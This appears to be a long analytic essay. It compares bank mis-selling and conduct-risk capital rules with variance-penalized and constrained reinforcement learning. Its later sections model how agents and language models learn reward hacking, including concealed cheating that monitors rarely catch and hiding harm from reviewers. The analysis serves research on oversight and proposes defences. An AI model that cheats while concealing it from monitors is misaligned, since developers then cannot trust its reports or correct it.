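Some misconduct also costs nothing until the market falls. Lloyds TSB sold the Extra Income and Growth Plan to customers who lost between 30% and 48% of their money when share prices fell between 2001 and 2003. The bank lost about £100 million. If prices had risen, the same sales might have produced no complaints and no entry in the loss data. An evaluator should therefore look at bad sales whether or not customers lost money.

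Szendrey and colleagues recommend methods that do not depend on past losses. A bank can ask its experts to estimate the size of rare events, and it can track complaints, including unfounded ones, since a rise may point to a fault in the product. They also suggest an inventory of products that records how staff are paid for selling each one, how customers can cancel it, and which features could mislead them. With such an inventory, a bank could have flagged PPI or discretionary commission in the first year of sales.

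### Many small claims or one large event

A bank that compensates thousands of customers for the same practice has to decide whether to record thousands of losses or one. Mitic, who was head of operational risk methodology at Santander UK, notes in *The problems with conduct risk loss aggregation* that combining the losses is recommended practice but may seriously distort the capital calculation.

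Suppose a bank pays 100,000 claims over ten years, averaging £2,000 each, all from one faulty product. The total is £200 million, or £20 million a year, whether the bank records the claims separately or as one combined event. In the table, separate claims arrive independently at a constant average rate, and their sizes have a standard deviation of £2,000. The combined event always costs £200 million and happens once in ten years on average.

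| How the bank records the losses | Average yearly loss | Worst year in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 separate claims | £20m | About £21m |
| One combined event | £20m | £400m |

Recording mis-selling claims separately makes them look like a predictable running cost, because the model treats them as independent even though they share a cause. Combining them into one event is more realistic, but the bank then has only one observation from which to estimate the size of the next event. If events happen once in ten years, the loss in the worst year in a thousand depends on roughly the worst event in a hundred. Two modellers could fit different curves to the one observation and arrive at very different amounts of capital, and the bank would have no data to tell which was right.

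The bank should record both the individual claims and the combined event. The claims show how often the product harms customers and how much each one loses, while the combined event shows what a single ruling can cost. The combined event should also include any fine for the same sales, because a separate entry would count one failure twice.

### The standardized approach

In March 2016 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes the international rules, proposed to stop using banks' own models for operational risk. The models were complex, and nobody could easily compare one bank's results with another's. The Committee had also seen how far actual losses exceeded the requirements. It adopted a single standardized approach in December 2017:

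Capital = business component × loss multiplier

The business component is between 12% and 18% of a measure of the bank's income. The loss multiplier increases with the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years:

Loss multiplier = ln[e − 1 + (15 × average loss / business component)^0.8]

where e is about 2.718. Take a bank with a business component of £1 billion and ordinary losses of £50 million a year. Its multiplier is 0.92, so it needs £0.92 billion of capital. If it then pays £2 billion for misconduct in one year, its ten-year average rises to £250 million and the requirement rises to £1.53 billion. The increase comes after the loss, and the new requirement would still not cover a second loss of the same size. Ten years later the loss drops out of the average.

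Regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have decided to do. Capital then depends only on income. If misconduct brings in an extra £100 million a year, the bank must hold about £15 million more capital, which costs it £1.5 million a year if shareholders expect a 10% return. The same amount of honest income would cost the same. The rule protects depositors to some extent, but it does not make misconduct less attractive than honest business.

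Banks objected to the use of their loss history, arguing that past misconduct is a poor guide to risk once they have closed the business involved. A bank that no longer sells PPI cannot mis-sell it again, yet a high multiplier would still make it hold capital against that risk. The Basel rules partly allow for this. A bank may ask its regulator for permission to exclude old losses, but it must show that it has no similar legal exposure and that the losses are not relevant to its remaining products.

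That second condition is sensible, as the later history of PPI shows. In 2014 the Supreme Court found that a lender had treated a borrower, Susan Plevin, unfairly by failing to tell her that 71.8% of her PPI premium went on commission. Johnson's motor finance case relied on the same part of the Consumer Credit Act. A bank that had stopped selling PPI but still paid secret commissions to car dealers therefore still faced the legal risk. The objection is much stronger where a bank has also changed how it pays and supervises its sellers.

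### Other explanations for the misconduct

Sales targets explain much of the misconduct without any reference to risk. Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts because their targets counted accounts, and car dealers charged more because the commission formula paid them to. A score based only on sales volume would have produced the same behaviour. In these cases, a variance penalty is better seen as a safeguard that would have failed than as the cause of the misconduct.

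Weak supervision is also well documented, especially in motor finance. The FCA's review found few examples of lenders overseeing dealers between 2007 and 2014. Up to 2019, oversight was typically done by the lenders' own sales staff, who also had to bring in business from the same dealers. Lenders usually deleted their records six years after an agreement ended, and for more than half of the discretionary files in the review they could no longer supply the lowest rate the dealer could have charged. These facts help explain why p was so low, and they are as consistent with the deterrence inequality as with careless management.

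Lenders prefer to blame changes in the law. Norman (2026), in *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*, reported their complaint that the regulator had decided on compensation first and looked for reasons afterwards. Gough Square Chambers, a group of barristers, objected in *Responding to the FCA consulation on Motor Finance redress* (2025) that the proposed scheme, which would have treated 44% of all agreements since 2007 as unfair, went much further than the remedies a court could award. The FCA replies in *Information for firms on motor finance complaints* that firms broke laws and regulations in force at the time.

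Both sides have a point. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed about the law, so a lender in 2010 could hardly have calculated p and F. Szendrey and colleagues give a clearer example of a change that banks had not prepared for. Hungary's laws to rescue people with foreign currency loans caused perhaps the largest recent loss in the country's banking sector. But 40% of the customers in the FCA's discretionary files heard nothing about commission, and Wells Fargo's staff should not have opened accounts without permission even under the law as it already stood.

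The last explanation is that the managers responsible expected to be gone before the fines arrived. The dates make this plausible for PPI, since a manager who sold policies in 1990 had 21 years to retire or change jobs before the banks began setting money aside. Proving it would take records of who approved the sales, what they earned and when they left. At Wells Fargo, the board did eventually penalize senior managers, cancelling or taking back more than $130 million in pay from the former chief executive and the former head of the branch network.

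None of the findings by the FCA, the Competition Commission or the US authorities described above shows a firm choosing misconduct because a risk-adjusted score favoured it. The nearest example is BNP Paribas, which did business with customers in embargoed countries between 2002 and 2012. According to Szendrey and colleagues, its senior managers knew that this broke the rules and carried on after investigations had begun. That shows a deliberate decision, but not how the managers weighed the risk. Better evidence would be an internal document that ranked products or branches by risk-adjusted return without counting expected penalties, and that led the firm to expand the harmful ones.

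## Training reinforcement learning agents when safety costs are rare or unlabelled

Few records show which score a bank's managers were trying to maximize, but the designer of a reinforcement learning agent has to write the objective down. An auditor can therefore trace a penalty from the data to the agent's policy and find where it stops having an effect. This is most likely to happen when harm is rare or unlabelled.

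### How variance-penalized training changes a policy

The 2012 algorithms of Tamar and colleagues adjust parameters that determine how likely the agent is to choose each action. After an episode with total reward R, they change the probabilities of that episode's actions in proportion to R, so actions from better episodes become more common. Averaged over many episodes, these changes follow the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest.

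The same episodes also provide a gradient for the variance, because the variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average reward, J. Each update moves the policy up the first gradient and, when the variance is above the designer's ceiling, down the second. Without the ceiling, the score is the plain variance-penalized objective, and a little algebra shows that the update is the same as ordinary training on an adjusted reward:

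Adjusted reward = R − λ(R − J)²

In the running example at λ = 5, suppose the agent currently chooses misconduct, so that J is 0.75% a month. A month of misconduct without a fine has an average adjusted reward of 0.8%, compared with about 0.3% for an honest month. An otherwise average month with a fine has an adjusted reward of about −238%. Over 240 months with one fine, the agent gets 239 small updates towards misconduct and one very large update away from it. Their sum favors honesty, consistent with the deterrence inequality, but until the first fine arrives every update tends to make misconduct more likely. Many training programs also limit the size of any single update, which, like clipping the reward, would shrink the large update and leave the small ones unchanged.

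Even with an accurate variance penalty, training may not find the best policy. Tamar and colleagues note that many of these problems are computationally intractable even when the designer knows exactly how the environment works. Their algorithms converge to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves the score, though a better policy may exist.

Later methods add a critic, a second model that estimates the value of each action in each situation, so that the policy can learn without waiting for the end of an episode. Variance-penalized versions usually had another critic for the variance. The 2026 method of Panda and colleagues replaces it with a measure of how much the value estimates fluctuate. One version measures how far each estimate is from its running average. The other trains ten copies of the value table, each on a random half of the agent's experience, and uses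 how much the copies differ as the variance. The policy update then favors actions for which the value minus λ times this variance estimate is high.

One test of the method used a 12-by-12 grid with a patch of noisy squares in the middle. Rewards on the patch are the same on average as elsewhere, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid it. A penalty constant of 0.1 cut the variance of the total reward from about 3,000 to about 500, with little change in the average. However, every visit to the patch provides data for estimating the variance, while a fine that comes once in 240 months provides very little.

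### What the cap does to a rare, large cost

Both variance estimates can spike early in training, so Panda and colleagues cap them at a fraction of the average size of the value estimates. In their experiments, the variance estimates settled well below the cap, which then had no effect. That makes sense when noise is steady, but the estimates may not stay below the cap when the variance comes from a rare fine.

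In the running example, with returns in percentages, λ = 0.05 and perfect variance estimates, the variance is 4 for the honest strategy and about 19 for misconduct. The values are 0.5 and 0.75, so even a cap equal to the whole average value is only about 0.6. Both variances exceed this cap, so both strategies receive the same penalty of 0.03 points, and misconduct scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.47.

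If the same returns are written as decimals, with λ = 5, the cap becomes 0.006. Both variances (0.0004 and 0.0019) are below it, so honesty scores higher. The result depends on the units because a variance is in squared units and a value is not. Misconduct can still score higher with decimals: if the fraction is 10%, the cap falls to 0.0006, and misconduct scores 0.44% against 0.30% for honesty. An auditor should calculate the cap in the program's units and compare it with the variance that one fine would add at its true frequency.

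Timing makes the problem worse, because the variance estimate is high for only a year or two after each fine and low for the rest of the twenty years. In the version with ten copies, a fine of 60 points reaches about half of them. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Panda and colleagues used on the grid, those copies drop by six points, and the disagreement adds about 9 to the variance estimate. After another 24 months without a fine, the copies have moved back together and less than 1 of that 9 remains. A cap designed to remove temporary spikes would remove most of this increase.

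Increasing the penalty constant isn't a reliable fix. In the superconductor case study, a constant of 0.01 reduced the standard deviation of the total reward from 6.78 to 2.52. At a constant of 1, the standard deviation rose back to 4.16 because the penalty had begun to outweigh the reward.

### Risk-sensitive objectives on maze tasks

In October 2026, *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* compared objectives for choosing between an agent's candidate actions, keeping the rest of the training the same. A critic estimated the whole distribution of returns for each candidate, and the objective turned that distribution into a score. The agent had to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over five training runs.

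| Objective | Maze with random teleporters | Maze with highly variable training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 38% | 84% |
| CVaR | 54% | 2% |
| Entropic risk (exponential utility) | 44% | 86% |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 46% | 85% |
| Sharpe ratio | 25% | 64% |
| Sortino ratio (counts only downside variability) | 30% | 70% |
| The paper's own rule | 71% | 93% |

The paper's rule gives extra weight to the lower part of the return distribution, by an amount the designer chooses. The Sharpe ratio did worse than the plain average in both mazes. The variance penalty helped in the first maze and made almost no difference in the second, even though its constant was tuned separately for each maze. The paper's rule also needed tuning. A setting of 7 worked best with the teleporters, but on one task in the second maze, every tested setting of 5 or more cut success to zero.

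These scores measure success at a task. No action in either maze harms anyone, and no penalty is missing from the data. An action with consistently high returns there reliably leads to the goal, so favoring low variance makes sense. But an agent whose misconduct goes unpunished also has consistently high returns, and a rule that is better at finding consistency could be quicker to choose that misconduct. The comparison is useful to a designer who wants a reliable robot, but it can't show which objective deters misconduct.

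### Batches with no labelled harm

Training usually works through episodes in batches. Suppose an agent causes harm in 2% of episodes and the labelling rate, q, is 10%, so that reviewers record one harmful episode in ten. Only 0.2% of episodes then have a recorded cost. The chance that a batch of 256 contains none is

(1 − 0.002)^256 ≈ 60%

If 2% of episodes are harmful and all of those are labelled, the chance that a batch of 256 episodes contains no labelled harm is (1 − 0.02)^256, or about 0.6%. If only 10% of harmful episodes are labelled, the chance rises to about 60%, so most batches appear safe even though the average batch still contains about five harmful episodes.

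A batch with no labels pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most reward, even if it is harmful. Batches with a label push too hard in the other direction, since a single label in 256 episodes gives a cost rate of 0.39%, about twice the recorded average. Over many batches the two errors cancel. Larger batches reduce both errors, as does mixing stored labelled episodes into later updates. A batch needs about 1,500 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one label, compared with 150 if all harmful episodes were labelled.

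A good estimate requires far more than one label. The relative error in an estimated rate is roughly 1/√k after k recorded harms, so reducing the error to about 20% requires 25 recorded harms, or 12,500 episodes at one recorded harm per 500 episodes. Pooling old episodes with new ones adds data, but the old episodes came from a policy that the agent no longer follows.

A theoretical result gives a floor for a related problem. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied an agent that maximizes the reward on the worst path that could possibly occur. They let the learner use a simulator to try any action in any situation as often as it liked, which removes the difficulty of reaching unusual situations. Even so, they proved that in some environments any algorithm needs a number of samples on the order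 of

S × A / p_min

where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and p_min is the smallest probability, above zero, of moving from one situation to another. With 100 situations, 5 actions and a p_min of 2%, this comes to about 25,000 samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. The intuition is simple: an event with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to show up, and the learner has to check every action in every situation. They also found an algorithm that needs only slightly more than this.

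If an agent can recognize harm only from a label, it must observe a labelled harm, which lowers the relevant probability to 0.2% and raises the requirement to about 250,000. The bound does not apply directly to variance-penalized training. A worst-path agent must find every possible disaster, however improbable, but needs to see each one only once. A variance penalty gives little weight to a disaster of fixed size once it is rare enough, but the agent must also learn how often the disaster happens.

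### What missing labels do to the mean and the variance

More data reduces the noise from empty batches, but it does nothing about the harms that reviewers missed. Let H be the share of episodes that are harmful and c the cost that the designer assigns to each. With full labels, the average cost is Hc and the variance is H(1 − H)c². If the program counts every unlabelled episode as costing zero, a cost appears with probability qH, and the figures become

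Average = qHc

Variance = qH(1 − qH)c²

When harm is rare and only a fraction q of harmful events are labelled, with the rest recorded as harmless, the estimated mean and variance of the harm are both about q times their correct values. The total penalty, which is the mean plus λ times the variance, therefore shrinks by the same factor. If a designer chose λ to make the penalty five times the gain from misconduct, then at q = 10% the actual penalty would be only half the gain.

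The obvious correction is to divide each recorded cost by q, so that one labelled episode stands in for ten harmful ones. This restores the average exactly, but dividing a cost by q divides its square by q², and the variance becomes

Variance after correction = Hc² × (1/q − H)

which is roughly 1/q times the correct value. With H at 2%, q at 10% and c at 1, the figures are as follows.

| Treatment of the labels | Average cost | Variance of cost |
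|---|---|---|
| Reviewers label every harm | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Missing labels count as zero | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Recorded costs divided by q | 0.020 | 0.200 |

About nine tenths of the variance in the last row comes from chance in which harms are labelled. The size of the extra deterrence, which a designer might welcome, therefore depends on how much reviewers can check. Doubling the number of reviewers, and with it q, would roughly halve the variance penalty even if the agent behaved the same way. The correction also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly flag one harmless episode in a thousand, about a third of all labels are false, and each false label carries ten times the normal cost.

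A better correction divides the average recorded cost by q, and the average squared recorded cost also by q rather than q². The variance is then the second result minus the square of the first. In the example, this gives 0.002/0.1 − 0.02², or 0.0196, which is correct. If harmful episodes also earn more reward, the correction should also divide the average product of reward and recorded cost by q. This removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy because it relies on the few harms that reviewers recorded.

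All of this assumes that every harm is equally likely to be labelled. Suppose instead that two kinds of harm are equally common and serious, but reviewers label 50% of one and 5% of the other. The overall labelling rate is 27.5%. If every labelled cost is divided by that rate, the agent's average penalty is 182% of the true cost for the first kind and 18% for the second, so it has a reason to switch from the first to the second.

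The correction fails altogether if the policy can lower q by concealing misconduct, whatever fixed value of q the program divides by. The recorded average depends on the product qH, so training gives the agent equal credit for reducing either factor by the same proportion. Reducing H usually means giving up the reward from misconduct, whereas reducing q may sacrifice almost none of it. If the agent learns to cause harm in ways that reviewers catch only 2% of the time, while the program still divides by 10%, the corrected cost falls from 0.020 to 0.004 with no reduction in harm. The agent could then double its harmful episodes, and the corrected cost would still be 60% below its original value.

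### Limiting the expected cost

The usual setup in safe reinforcement learning, with a limit, d, on expected cost, is called a constrained Markov decision process. A common training method turns the limit into a price, μ, which the program subtracts from the reward for each unit of cost. After each batch it updates the price:

new μ = the larger of 0 and μ + step size × (average cost in the batch − d)

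The penalty weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays under. Unlike with a variance penalty, the designer doesn't have to guess the right λ, and honest work with variable results incurs no extra penalty.

However, the constrained method needs the same labels. Suppose the designer sets d at 0.5% harmful episodes, the agent causes harm in 2%, and q is 10%. The recorded rate is 0.2%, which is already under the limit. The constraint's penalty weight therefore falls to zero, and nothing deters the agent from causing more harm until the true rate reaches 5%. A variance penalty with the same missing labels would keep about a tenth of its strength, so missing labels can weaken the constraint more, even though it looks safer.

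If q is known and fixed, the designer can lower the limit on recorded harm to qd, or 0.05%. An agent that just meets this limit produces an average of one label in 2,000 episodes, so 88% of batches of 256 episodes would contain no labels. The penalty weight would fall a little after each batch without a label and jump after each batch with one. A small step size makes the jumps smaller, but it also slows the response to a real rise in harm.

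### Spreading one label over many steps

Reviewers often judge a whole episode without identifying the action that caused the harm. The agent must then learn which of several hundred steps to avoid. Two methods from 2026 divide the label among the steps and then use ordinary constrained training.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) estimates the cost of each step using labels from reviewers who only accept or reject an episode, or the part of it up to some checkpoint. A neural network reads the episode step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted chance that the episode is still acceptable, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98, the predicted chance is 0.49 and the costs are 0.01, 0.69 and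 0.02, so the middle step accounts for most of the cost. The method also sends reviewers the episodes whose cost it is least sure of.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, in which robots had to run or circle without going too fast or leaving a marked area. An episode was acceptable if its total cost, which the agent never saw, was no more than 25. TraCeS met this limit on all eight tasks in their main table, with average costs from 11.3 to 24.1, while a simpler method with the same information met it on three. TraCeS also used fewer labelled episodes, about 2,700 to 5,800 per task compared with 6,000 or 12,000. Safety sometimes reduced performance. On one running task, the reward was 21% lower than that of a standard method that knew the true cost.

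The labels in these tests were far better than those in the 2% example. A program generated them from the true cost, with a checkpoint every 5 or 20 steps, and the network trained on existing data before the agent began to learn. In a small study with a human reviewer and 100 labelled episodes per training run, agents trained with TraCeS again broke the rule less often than those trained with competing methods. The rule was that the robot should not fall over, and a reviewer can easily see a fall.

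When reviewers miss harm, the network learns to repeat their mistakes. Low and colleagues explain that the network assigns little blame to a step if similar steps are also common in accepted episodes. If reviewers label only 10% of harmful episodes as harmful, the other 90% are accepted. The network's best prediction for a harmful episode is then a 90% chance of acceptance, which gives the episode a total cost of about 0.105. In their main tests, Low and colleagues required 90% of episodes to be acceptable, which allows the same average cost, so an agent that caused harm in every episode would satisfy the constraint.

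The driving experiments in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of past episodes, with no way to get more labels from reviewers. A supervisor stops an episode at the first unsafe step. Stopped episodes have a cost of 1, and all others have a cost of 0. A neural network predicts the final cost from each successive part of the episode, and a step's cost is how much it changes the prediction. A correction at the last step makes the step costs add up to the recorded label.

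Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the supervisor stopped the episode. The step costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1, with the largest share on the third step. Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading the cost this way leaves the best policy unchanged, however poor the network's predictions are. In practice it makes learning easier, because the critic receives some of the cost as danger builds up, before the final step.

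Gelo and colleagues trained on 5,000 episodes of simulated highway driving and 5,000 of a robot arm reaching past a hazard. The method cut the rate of safety violations to roughly a fifth, with no statistically significant effect on reward in the highway task. For each method, they trained policies under several cost limits and reported the one with the fewest violations, so a designer who trains only once should expect a smaller improvement. They caution that the steps the network finds tend to precede a violation but may not cause it.

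The proof that makes the method trustworthy when labels are correct also guarantees that it preserves incorrect ones. If the supervisor had missed the harm in the four-step episode, the episode's label would be 0. The first three steps would still have costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, but the correction would give the last step a cost of −0.7, bringing the total to zero.

Gelo and colleagues tested their method with wrong labels. In one experiment they moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps, and in another they reversed the labels of a random 20% of episodes. Their method held up better than the alternatives in both. But after a 20% reversal, four out of five harmful episodes still have the right label. When only 10% of harmful episodes are labelled harmful, the other 90% are wrongly labelled safe, so every error makes the agent look safer.

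When labels are missing at random, TraCeS gives every harmful episode it recognizes the same small cost, whether or not a reviewer caught it. A batch of 256 then contains about five episodes with a cost, so few batches have none. If the designer knows q, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful episode, dividing the predicted chance of rejection by q restores the average cost. This doesn't inflate the variance, because the prediction has already averaged out the randomness in the labels. By contrast, the last-step correction of Gelo and colleagues puts that randomness back into each episode's total cost.

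Neither method can detect a kind of harm that no reviewer labels. Reviewers accepted every episode in the data that contains it, so both networks learn to predict zero cost for it, and further training on the same labels makes them more confident in that prediction.

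## Training language models when only some harms are detected

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and a model that causes an undetected harm still receives the full reward. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to one task, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a coding task. Four solve the problem honestly, ten fail, and two cheat by getting credit without solving it. A monitor, often a second model that looks for misconduct, catches one of the cheats, and the developer withholds the reward for that program.

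The average reward in the group is 5/16, or about 0.31. The cheat that the monitor missed scores 0.69 above average, the same as an honest solution, while the one it caught scores 0.31 below, the same as an honest failure. On a hard task, cheating can therefore spread even if the monitor catches most of it. For example, if honest attempts succeed 25% of the time and the monitor catches 70% of cheats, the average reward is 0.30 for cheating and 0.25 for honest work.

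This arithmetic supports only the claim that the reward favours undetected harm. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces such behaviour. There is least evidence on whether deployed models behave this way.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward signals

Many developers score each answer on several qualities, such as correctness, safety and format, and average the scores. A high score for correctness can then make up for a failure on safety. To prevent this, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) proposed a variance penalty in *RVPO* (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization).

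The method first puts the signals on a common scale. For each signal, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives every answer a normalized score, Z. It then combines an answer's scores with a soft minimum:

Combined score = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−kZ) over the signals)

When k is close to zero, this is the plain average. When k is very large, it is the lowest of the signals. In between, if the signals do not differ much, it is approximately

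Combined score ≈ average of the signals − (k/2) × variance between the signals

The soft minimum looks like the variance-penalized objective with λ = k/2, but it penalizes variance between the signals for one answer, not between episodes. An answer that scores +1 for correctness and −1 for safety has an average of zero, the same as an answer that scores zero on both. With k = 1, the soft minimum is −0.43 for the first answer and zero for the second.

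Montero and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical questions. Each question came with 5 to 17 criteria, and a judge model marked each one as met or not met. The researchers then tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with separate scoring criteria. The table gives scores at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| How training combined the criteria | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
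|---|---|---|---|
| Average of normalized signals | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Average minus the variance between signals | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| Lowest signal only | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.217 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.072 | 0.160 | 0.143 |

Much of the soft minimum's advantage over the plain average came from avoiding a collapse late in training. If a developer had stopped each run at its best point, the largest model would have scored 0.254 with the soft minimum and 0.207 with the average, and the smallest would have scored almost the same with either. The explicit variance penalty was erratic, and it gave the smallest model its worst final score of any method. Montero and colleagues chose their settings for k on the 7-billion-parameter model without a separate set of tuning questions, so the results at that size may be slightly inflated.

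The method strongly deters failures that a signal records. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 fails a safety criterion, and all 16 are average on nine other criteria. The failing answer's normalized safety score is about −3.9. Averaging the ten signals gives it −0.39, while the soft minimum with k at 2 gives it about −2.7, a penalty about seven times as large.

If the judge misses that failure, all 16 answers have the same safety score, so their normalized scores are all zero. Neither method then penalizes the harm, whatever the value of k. The variance between signals can reflect a harm only if at least one signal measures it.

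Montero and colleagues simulated an unreliable judge by randomly reversing half of its marks on one criterion. The soft minimum gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 2.10 times when only the lowest signal counted, and the researchers detected no effect on HealthBench scores. These errors did not depend on the answer's content, and Montero and colleagues say their tests do not cover misconduct that a judge consistently fails to recognize.

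### A model of open and concealed cheating

When a monitor catches some forms of misconduct more often than others, a penalty makes the less detectable forms relatively more rewarding. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, worked out when this leads to concealed cheating, defined as cheating that the monitor, for whatever reason, detects less often than open cheating.

In the model, an agent receives one task at a time, and some tasks have no honest solution. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly, or report that the task is impossible. A completed task earns a reward of 1. Honest work reduces the agent's payoff by e, cheating reduces it by a small amount a, and concealing the cheating reduces it by a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability dO and concealed cheating with the lower probability dK, and the developer withholds the reward whenever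 the monitor detects either. The agent assigns probability w to the task having no honest solution.

| Action | Average payoff under the penalty | In Hochberg's example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (1 − w)(1 − e) | 0.95 if the task is certainly solvable, 0 if it certainly is not |
| Open cheating | 1 − dO − a | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − dK − c − a | 0.87 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 |

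In the example, dO is 0.9, dK is 0.1, e is 0.05, a is 0.01 and c is 0.02. Without a penalty, open cheating earns 0.99, more than any other action. With the penalty, three conditions determine the outcome.

The agent prefers concealed to open cheating if

dO − dK > c (condition 1)

In the example, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.02, so concealment would be worthwhile even if its downside were many times larger.

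The penalty stops cheating on impossible tasks only if concealed cheating earns less than giving up. When condition 1 holds, this requires

dK > 1 − c − a (condition 2)

The monitor would therefore have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating, and in the example it catches 10%.

An agent is often unsure whether it can solve a task. It chooses concealed cheating over honest work if

w > 1 − (1 − dK − c − a)/(1 − e) (condition 3)

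The right side is about 0.08 here, so concealed cheating has the higher average payoff if the agent sees more than about an 8% chance that the task is impossible. Below that, honest work does better on average, and the penalty works as the developer intended.

A developer who looks only at the monitor's reports can wrongly conclude that cheating has almost disappeared. In Hochberg's example, 30% of tasks are impossible and the agent knows which ones. After the developer introduces the penalty, the share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%. The agent works honestly on every solvable task, which is an improvement, but it still cheats on all the impossible ones.

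A fine on top of the withheld reward can stop concealed cheating, but in the example it must exceed 8.7 times the reward. This follows from the risk-neutral deterrence condition, g < pF. Concealed cheating gains 0.97 after costs and is detected 10% of the time, so the total loss on detection must exceed 9.7, of which the withheld reward provides 1. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes, the fine must exceed 17.4, because honest agents are then sometimes fined too. If the monitor flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no fine can make concealed cheating less rewarding than giving up.

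The developer cannot infer dK from the monitor's flags alone, and so cannot calculate the right fine from them. A flag rate of 3% could mean that 3% of episodes involve cheating and the monitor catches all of them, or that 30% do and it catches a tenth of them.

### What a variance penalty adds

Hochberg's agent maximizes only its average payoff. Adding a variance penalty changes little if the only sanction is a withheld reward. Cheating then earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if not, so the variance of its reward is d(1 − d), where d is the detection rate. This variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both open cheating, which is detected at a rate of 0.9, and concealed cheating, which is detected at a rate of 0.1. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from both, and the whole advantage of concealment, 0.78, remains.

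The variance penalty encourages further concealment. At a detection rate of 1%, the variance is only 0.0099, so a larger λ increases the advantage of well-concealed cheating over open cheating.

Honest work also has a variance when the agent is unsure of success. Its reward is 1 with probability 1 − w and 0 otherwise, so the variance is w(1 − w). For any w between 10% and 90%, this is larger than the 0.09 variance of concealed cheating. On those tasks, raising λ penalizes honest work more than cheating, as it did for the agent that could fake a completed task. As a result, λ has almost no effect on when the agent starts to cheat. The agent switches to concealed cheating at w = 8.4% with no variance penalty and at about 9.7% with λ = 5.

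Concealed cheating becomes worse than giving up only when λ reaches about 9.7. At that λ, the agent also gives up on any task to which it assigns more than about a 10% chance of being impossible. If the monitor caught only 1% of concealed cheating, λ would have to be about 97, and the agent would abandon any task with more than about a 1% chance of being impossible. This kind of risk aversion stops the agent from cheating by making it abandon doubtful tasks rather than attempt them honestly.

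A variance penalty is much more useful when combined with a fine. If the monitor never flags honest behaviour, setting λ = 1 lowers the fine needed to make concealed cheating worse than giving up from 8.7 to about 1.8 times the reward. The same effect lowered the break-even fine in the investment example. It occurs only if detection is common enough for the fines to affect training and no other part of the program clips them.

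### Hochberg's alternatives to a penalty

A developer can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw in the task that lets cheating earn credit. Concealment then has a downside and no benefit, whatever the detection rate. This is the most dependable change in the model, although cheating fades slowly on impossible tasks, where it has little downside and honest work earns nothing. In practice, developers mostly repair the flaws that their monitors reveal. Hochberg notes that repair may therefore also favour cheating that the monitors cannot detect.

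A developer can also keep the penalty and reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. This reward must exceed what concealed cheating earns, 0.87 in the example, so it has to be nearly as large as the reward for solving a task. The developer then needs to check some of the reports, since an agent could otherwise earn the reward by declaring solvable tasks impossible.

Checking more reports deters false ones, but it can also lead an unsure agent to cheat instead of reporting. With a payment of 1 and checks on 20% of reports, an agent that knows which tasks are impossible has no reason to cheat or to file false reports. An unsure agent still prefers concealed cheating when w is between about 8% and 35%, because a check might show that the task was solvable and lose it the payment. Checking 14% of reports would remove that range, but the agent would then report every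 task with a w above 8%, including many that it could have solved. The developer needs to know dK to calculate the 14% rate.

When Hochberg replaced the formulas with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the timing of the reward for reporting mattered. When this reward and the penalty started together, 50 of 100 training runs still ended in concealed cheating. With Adam, a common training algorithm, all 50 runs did. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports. Hochberg suggests that training on solvable tasks, where a report is false and earns less than honest work, had discouraged reports in general.

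To find out whether a penalty has worked, a developer can run a second monitor that isn't used in training. If this monitor caught 60% of concealed cheating in the example, it would flag 18% of episodes while the training monitor flagged 3%. Auditing about 50 episodes would detect a gap that size 80% of the time. The comparison fails if the second monitor misses the same cheating as the first, and a gap could also arise because the second monitor raises more false alarms.

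### Whether training finds concealed cheating

Even if concealed cheating has the highest payoff, training can reinforce it only after the model has tried it. In Hochberg's simulations with ordinary gradient training, concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it started as about 1% of the agent's actions. When it started at about 0.1%, the median was 18,450 updates, and in 7 of 20 runs it had not taken over after 20,000. A penalty may therefore appear to work throughout training because concealed cheating is too rare to take over before training ends, and may fail in a longer run.

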